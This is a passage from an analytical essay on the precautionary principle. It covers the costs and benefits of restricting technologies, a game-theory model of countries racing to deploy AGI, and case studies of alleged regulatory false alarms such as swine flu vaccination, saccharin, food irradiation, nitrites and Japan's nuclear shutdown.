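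The break-even probability also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If the delay only halved the risk, the break-even probability would double to about 0.31%. Errors in the calculation can also change results like these. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends Jones's analysis, includes a table of the best length for a pause. In August 2025 its author reported that the code behind the table had failed to find the best answers, and that the corrected results favored a pause in some additional cases.

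### Displacement and racing

All these figures assume that restriction removes the danger. If a government restricts a technology at home, companies may develop it abroad, possibly with less care. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if development stays at home and 3% if it moves. The restriction lowers the total risk only if the chance of a move is less than two in three. The restriction may also leave society more exposed to other catastrophes that the technology could have prevented, and the regulator has to add that risk to the total.

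Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competition can make rivals ignore even an enormous danger. He models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The technology is safe with probability π and then worth *V*. If it is unsafe, both countries lose *D*, whichever one deployed it. The leader pays a cost of *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are:

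Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. A country prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

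For example, suppose the winner takes everything, π is 90% and *I* is 10. The next table shows the lowest value the technology must have to be worth deploying under each of three comparisons.

| Comparison | If *D* is 1,000 | If *D* is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 11 | 11 |
| Leading is better for the leader than if nobody deploys | 122 | 1,122 |
| Deployment is better for both countries together | 233 | 2,233 |

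If each country believes it is the more careful one, the danger makes it more eager to go first. With *D* at 1,000, a country that put its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80% would deploy even a worthless technology to stop the rival from deploying it first.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. When *V* is 50 and *D* is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100, but both would get 0 if neither deployed. A country that trusted its rival to wait would therefore have no reason to deploy. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they model countries before a race begins, while in his model the race is already under way.

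The two results have different implications for what Tan calls warning shots, disasters too small to end civilisation. He thinks they would not slow the race, since a higher estimate of *D* doesn't change when leading is better than following. But a higher estimate does raise the value at which a country would want to break an agreement to wait. In the example, raising *D* from 1,000 to 10,000 raises that value from 122 to 1,122. A warning shot could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if it didn't slow a race between countries that don't trust each other.

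Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Eliminating the suicide region would require a deposit of 2*D*, which he admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would help. Countries could also agree to share the benefits. In the example where *D* is 1,000, the follower would need about 48% of them for this to work.

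He is less optimistic about inspections alone. A country that saw its rival was years behind could slow down and work on safety, but if it saw that the rival was about to succeed, it might rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the benefits.

Displacement is thus a serious objection to a restriction that only one country adopts, but less so if its main rivals adopt it too. Even a restriction in one country can be worthwhile if that country is well ahead, because its rivals may need years to catch up.

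### Which restriction fits which conditions

Sunstein argues for strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability. He applies this argument to AI where it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", by which he means postponing the precautions rather than the technology. He offers this as a judgement, not a rule, and describes his article as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

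This is compatible with his warning about miracles, because "strong" need not mean permanent, and a ten-year delay would preserve most of a miracle's benefits. He also cites experiments in which people chose a rule for distributing income. Most preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum, rather than simply maximise the average or do the best for the worst off. He sees this as indirect support for treating precautions similarly, which fits the idea of a limit on the total risk of catastrophe.

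The case for restriction can then take a simple form. Let *p* be the risk if a government permits the technology, and *r* the total risk that remains if it restricts it, including any from displacement and from catastrophes the technology would have prevented. If *B* is the benefit forgone and *L* the loss from catastrophe, restriction is worthwhile when:

*p* − *r* > *B*/*L*

Suppose *p* is 2%, and a restriction has a 50% chance of moving development to a country where the risk is 3% and otherwise eliminates the risk. If the restriction has no other effect on risk, *r* is 1.5%, a reduction of half a percentage point. That is more than the 0.16% needed to justify the ten-year delay in the earlier example, but far less than the 13% needed for a permanent ban. A regulator who cannot estimate *p* may still be confident that the reduction exceeds a very low threshold, so not knowing the probabilities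 is less of an obstacle to a temporary restriction than to a permanent one.

If *B* and *L* cannot be measured on a common scale, the regulator cannot calculate this threshold. The case for restriction is then clearest when the benefit given up is modest or only delayed, and the people at risk would not share in it.

The appropriate form of restriction depends mainly on whether anyone can detect the hazard in time and whether research is likely to remove it.

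| Form | Conditions that support it |
|---|---|
| Licensing | There is a credible route to catastrophe, and known safeguards can block it |
| Staged release | Limited use would reveal the hazard, and the regulator could still withdraw the technology |
| Moratorium | Even limited use could cause the catastrophe, but research may make the technology safe, and the main rivals will also stop or are far behind |
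| Ban | Even limited use could cause the catastrophe, no safeguard is in prospect, the benefits are modest or available in another way, and other countries will enforce the ban too |

Licensing needs the least evidence to justify it because it sacrifices the fewest benefits. It also takes the decision away from developers, as the argument from consent requires. Staged release suits a technology whose harms appear gradually, such as a crop that might affect insects. A regulator could ban the open release of an organism that could spread from a single escape, while allowing research in sealed laboratories. Banning one dangerous use is much easier to justify than banning a whole technology, since people keep most of the benefits.

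A moratorium needs a date for reviewing the research, because without one it may become a permanent ban that nobody has justified. A permanent ban is the hardest restriction to justify, since future people would lose the technology's benefits as well as avoid its danger. It is easiest to justify when people could get most of those benefits more safely in other ways.

The hardest case is a technology that could cause a catastrophe on first use and that rival countries refuse to stop developing. A moratorium in one country might then raise the total risk, and a licence might require safeguards that nobody has invented. Read suggests that people should also reduce their future exposure to dangerous uncertainty, so that they need the precautionary principle less often. In a race, this would mean negotiating inspections and a division of the benefits before any country is close enough to success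 to gain from breaking the agreement.

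## What restrictions on technologies have prevented and cost

Past cases provide some evidence of how much danger restrictions remove and what people give up for them. Critics of precaution point to false alarms, in which governments acted against something harmless, while defenders point to warnings that governments ignored until people had died. Each side has plenty of examples, so counting both kinds of case would be more informative, but a fair count is surprisingly hard to do.

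### Missed warnings and alleged false alarms

The best-known collection of ignored warnings came out in 2001. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains that this first volume examined past hazards to workers, public health and the environment, and whether people could have acted early enough to prevent the harm. The cases ranged from the collapse of California's sardine fishery to asbestos and mad cow disease. All were false negatives, meaning that nobody acted in time on an early warning. The editors had also invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

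The collection shows that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but not how far to trust a new warning, because the editors chose cases where they thought the warning had been right.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for the missing false alarms. The chapter draws on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications.

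To count as a real false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, with a ban, a label or some other restriction, and not merely ordered more research. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", which starts at 67% on the scale they used, that the activity did not pose that risk. For the evidence, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, and then on journal articles. Their list divides as follows:

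| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

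Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. Citing leaked documents as evidence, they suspect that some companies complain of over-regulation to discourage precaution.

### What a count of four can show

Four out of 88 is about 4.5%, but this is not the rate at which precautionary regulation goes wrong, because the 88 cases are a sample of alleged mistakes rather than of regulations. The count leaves out any mistakes that nobody wrote about. Wiener, defending a comparison of European and American policy, argues that describing regulations accurately requires a representative sample of them. That comparison covered 100 risks and, according to *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017), found neither side consistently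 more precautionary. But it measured how strict governments were, not how often they were right. The rate of missed warnings is also unknown, so the two kinds of error can't be compared by counting these examples.

In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the 2001 volume, Maynard calls it "very odd" that the editors reported finding no good examples of false alarms. Some false alarms may be impossible to find. For example, companies may abandon many drugs early in development because of a worrying laboratory test. Since nobody then takes those drugs, nobody learns whether they would have done harm.

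Hansen and Tickner's standard of proof also keeps the number of false alarms low. They point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, because it demands strong evidence of safety. Such a standard would confirm very few false alarms, however many there were. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as unsettled because the long-term evidence was thin, although most reviews had concluded that phones were probably safe for the first ten years of use. They also classed genetically modified crops as unsettled. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list.

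Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the 2007 study used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. This could explain why it found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but are confident that the literature contains few false alarms.

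Cox's objection probably doesn't affect all 28 cases equally. The conclusions that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and that chemicals damaged the ozone layer don't depend on generous criteria. The objection is more worrying for disputed cases such as dioxin, where Cox says the study took children's assumed exposure to contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real.

Even a real risk may not justify the regulation against it. Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm covers only risks that turned out not to exist, while critics often use the term for minor risks that governments regulate too heavily. Acid rain was not a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition. An American government assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not then known to be harmed by it, but that some sensitive ones were, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. The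 classification doesn't address whether the controls were worth their cost.

### How many false alarms would be too many

Regulators might also have raised few false alarms only because they wait for strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest this themselves, arguing that agencies try hard to avoid false alarms, that judicial review and cost-benefit requirements slow them down, and that regulated industries threaten to challenge them. If so, we can learn little from the record about what would happen if regulators acted on weaker evidence, as many defenders of precaution want.

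Suppose regulators suspect 1,000 products, of which 100 are hazardous. If they require strong evidence, they restrict half of the hazardous products and 1% of the harmless ones. If they accept weak evidence, they restrict 90% of the hazardous products and 20% of the harmless ones.

| Evidence required | Hazards restricted | Hazards missed | Harmless products restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 50 | 9 |
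| Weak | 90 | 10 | 180 |

Under the weaker requirement, two-thirds of restrictions are false alarms, compared with about 15% under the stronger one, so critics could easily find examples. But in the regulator's payoff table from earlier, missing a hazard is a loss of 1,000 and restricting a harmless technology is a loss of 90. With those figures, total losses are 50,810 under the stronger requirement and 26,200 under the weaker one. The stronger requirement would be better only if the loss from a missed hazard were less than about 385.

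A good policy can produce many false alarms, and a small number may be a sign of too little precaution. Judging a policy also requires knowing how much harm false alarms and missed hazards each cause.

The existing record can't easily show which requirement for evidence works better, because governments have not followed a single one. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European Union laws and judicial decisions and found that legislation did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidance on precaution. Courts were more consistent and tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard. Some precautions were therefore based on fairly good evidence and others on much less.

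### Four precautions that proved unnecessary

Two of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms involved no restriction on a technology. One was a vaccination campaign. In the other, the United States Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more corn in 1971 because it expected a plant disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

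In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic, and two popular theories about the timing of pandemics suggested that another was due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution".

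The pandemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government suspended the campaign because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The campaign cost roughly $224 million, including compensation and legal costs.

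The decision to spend $135 million on vaccination was not obviously bad. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the spending was worthwhile in purely financial terms as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, or about 11.5% at the eventual cost of $224 million. Nobody had a reliable figure for the probability, but officials had some reason to think it was higher than that.

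They may still have overlooked a better option. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept the choice open, and with hindsight it would have avoided the deaths from the vaccine. The director of the Center for Disease Control and some colleagues thought distributing the doses would take too long once people started falling ill, as it had in 1957, when health workers gave only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. Waiting for information is of little use if it arrives too late to act on. But according to Hansen and Tickner, the committee never properly discussed storage, and many of the scientists involved thought there was little to lose by going ahead, as if the precaution carried no risk of its own.

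More research might have prevented the swine flu false alarm, although Hansen and Tickner say it could not have prevented any of the four. They describe a British study in which researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. An American study of monkeys also suggested the disease would be mild. The scientists running the campaign knew of the British results. The evidence was too limited to rule out a pandemic, but it strengthened the case for storing the vaccine.

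In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the way saccharin caused cancer in rats probably didn't apply to people. Regulators couldn't have known this at the time, and the mistake did fairly little harm because people could still buy saccharin.

Restricting food irradiation, which kills pests and bacteria with radiation, is a more expensive example. American regulators allowed irradiation for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review declared irradiated food safe in 1981, and the United States began approving new uses in 1983. A 1993 estimate put American losses from food-borne disease at up to $5.3 billion a year. Irradiation could have prevented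 only some of these losses, and many consumers didn't want irradiated food, so the delay cost much less than that. But the Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs.

Hansen and Tickner think the restriction did consumers little harm, because producers could have made food safer with better hygiene. But better hygiene reduced the harm from this false alarm only to the extent that producers adopted it, and Hansen and Tickner say it is unclear whether producers did.

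They also argue that the four mistakes led to innovation. The swine flu campaign left the United States with a national system for monitoring disease and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. But a government can pay for disease monitoring without vaccinating 40 million people. The argument also includes products that restrictions encouraged but omits any they discouraged, which are much harder to identify.

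### When the precaution has victims too

The worst mistakes may be precautions that do more harm than the real dangers they address. Hansen and Tickner exclude such cases from their count of false alarms because the original concern was justified, but Sunstein's objection to precaution rests on them.

In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Commercially cured meat had caused only seven known botulism outbreaks in the United States and Canada since 1899, and many people credited nitrites for this. A ban could therefore have reduced the risk of cancer but increased the risk of botulism.

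In 1978 the regulators chose a third option, requiring producers to use less nitrite and to combine it with vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the formation of nitrosamines. They monitored bacon production in three phases and helped companies that had trouble complying. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Average nitrite levels in cured meat later fell to a fifth of what they had been, with no loss of protection against botulism. The conflict between the two dangers disappeared once regulators stopped treating a ban as the only serious precaution. This won't always be possible, since it depended on a cheap chemical that removed one danger without increasing the other.

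After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and fossil fuels replaced them, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people responded to the higher prices by using less energy, and that more of them died during very cold weather. By their estimate, the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Health Economics* as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021).

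Energy prices often rise for reasons that also affect health in other ways, such as a change in the economy. Neidell and colleagues treat this rise as independent of such factors because the shutdown caused it, which makes it easier to attribute the extra deaths to prices. Their estimate covers only deaths from higher prices, but closing the reactors could also kill people through air pollution from burning more fossil fuel.

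Judging whether the shutdown was a mistake requires comparing these deaths with those that future accidents would have caused, because closing the other reactors could not save the victims of the accident that had already happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a shutdown causes 500 deaths a year and another accident would cause 10,000. The shutdown then saves lives on average if it prevents an accident that has more than a 5% chance of happening each year.

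That probability may be very uncertain. In 1975 the Rasmussen report estimated that an American reactor had between a one in 25,000 and a one in 250 chance each year of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island. The estimate didn't allow for human error. In a country with 50 such reactors, the chance of at least one such accident would be between about 0.2% and 18% a year. If the chance of a much deadlier accident were equally uncertain, nobody could tell from such a wide range whether it was above 5%.

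The Japanese evidence still undermines the idea that closing reactors is automatically the safe choice. A long shutdown is harder to defend than a short one for inspections, because high electricity prices keep causing deaths for as long as they last, while inspectors may learn most of what they can early on.

It is often harder to tell whether precaution caused a particular harm. Some critics blame it for the end of nuclear construction in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and for the country's later dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in decline. By late 1975, power companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects and cancelled nine, and they ordered only 11 more units between 1975 and 1978. High interest rates, rising construction costs and slower growth in demand had made the plants unattractive. Precaution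 may have added to these problems, but it can't explain the whole decline.

People can also take harmful precautions without any regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, and health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner are right not to count this as a regulatory error, but it shows that a regulator who publicises weak evidence of a hazard may cause harm without restricting anything.

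### What separated the cheap mistakes from the expensive ones

Four questions help to compare these cases: whether there was a plausible way for serious harm to occur, how uncertain its probability was, what people gave up, and whether the government could reverse the precaution as it learned more.

| Precaution | Plausible route to harm | Uncertainty about probability | What people gave up | Reversibility |
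|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | New strain resembling the 1918 virus | No reliable estimate | About $224 million and some lives | The campaign could stop, but its injuries remained |
| Saccharin labels | Cancer in rats | Unknown for people | Little, since saccharin stayed on sale | Easy to remove, but the science took a long time |
| Withdrawal of permission for irradiated bacon | Fewer surviving offspring in animal studies | High at first, lower after the 1981 review | Some protection against food poisoning | New approvals for other foods from 1983 |
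| Nitrite limits | Formation of cancer-causing compounds | Unknown for people | The cost of changing production | Easy to adjust |
| Closing Japan's reactors | Another nuclear accident | Disputed | Cheaper electricity and some lives | Reactors can restart, but the deaths are permanent |

All five precautions were based on a plausible mechanism for harm, including the three that proved unnecessary. Requiring such a mechanism, as Steel and others propose, would therefore not have prevented these false alarms. The damage from a mistake depended more on the precaution than on the quality of the warning. Labels and limits let people keep most of the benefits, while the vaccination campaign and the reactor closures put many lives at risk.

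A precaution that is legally easy to lift may still last for decades if nobody produces the evidence for lifting it. Hansen and Tickner argue that over-regulation tends to do less lasting damage than missed warnings because governments can quickly notice and correct it. That was true of swine flu, where the threat would either appear the following winter or not. But irradiation received no new approvals for 15 years, although the law could have changed at any time.

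### Catastrophes that did not happen

Most of the 88 cases concern harm to particular groups of people, such as patients, consumers or the neighbours of a waste site. Very few could have become global catastrophes. The clearest examples are global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which Hansen and Tickner classify as real risks. Swine flu is a possible third, but it was a false alarm. These cases are too few to give a useful error rate, so the record of ordinary hazards is weak evidence about restrictions meant to prevent human extinction.

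A successful restriction is also hard to recognise. Suppose governments banned 100 technologies, each of which had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, the bans would prevent one catastrophe. But there is a 37% chance that none of the technologies would have caused one, and then society would have given up the benefits of all 100 for nothing. Historians would see 100 bans and no catastrophe either way, so they could not tell from the absence of a catastrophe whether the bans had prevented one.

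Later research can sometimes help show whether a feared harm was real. Studies of how saccharin causes cancer in rats showed that the fear about people was probably mistaken, without waiting to see whether bladder cancer became more common. This works when scientists can study the mechanism of harm without causing the harm. If even a small experiment might cause a catastrophe, they have to rely on theory and safer substitutes for the experiment, and their conclusions will be less certain.

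If one country bans a pesticide and another allows it, researchers can also compare the health of farm workers in both. But the comparison works only if the damage stays in the country that allowed the product. A self-spreading organism or the loss of the ozone layer would also harm the country that imposed the ban. No comparison is possible for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make it if the warning proved correct.
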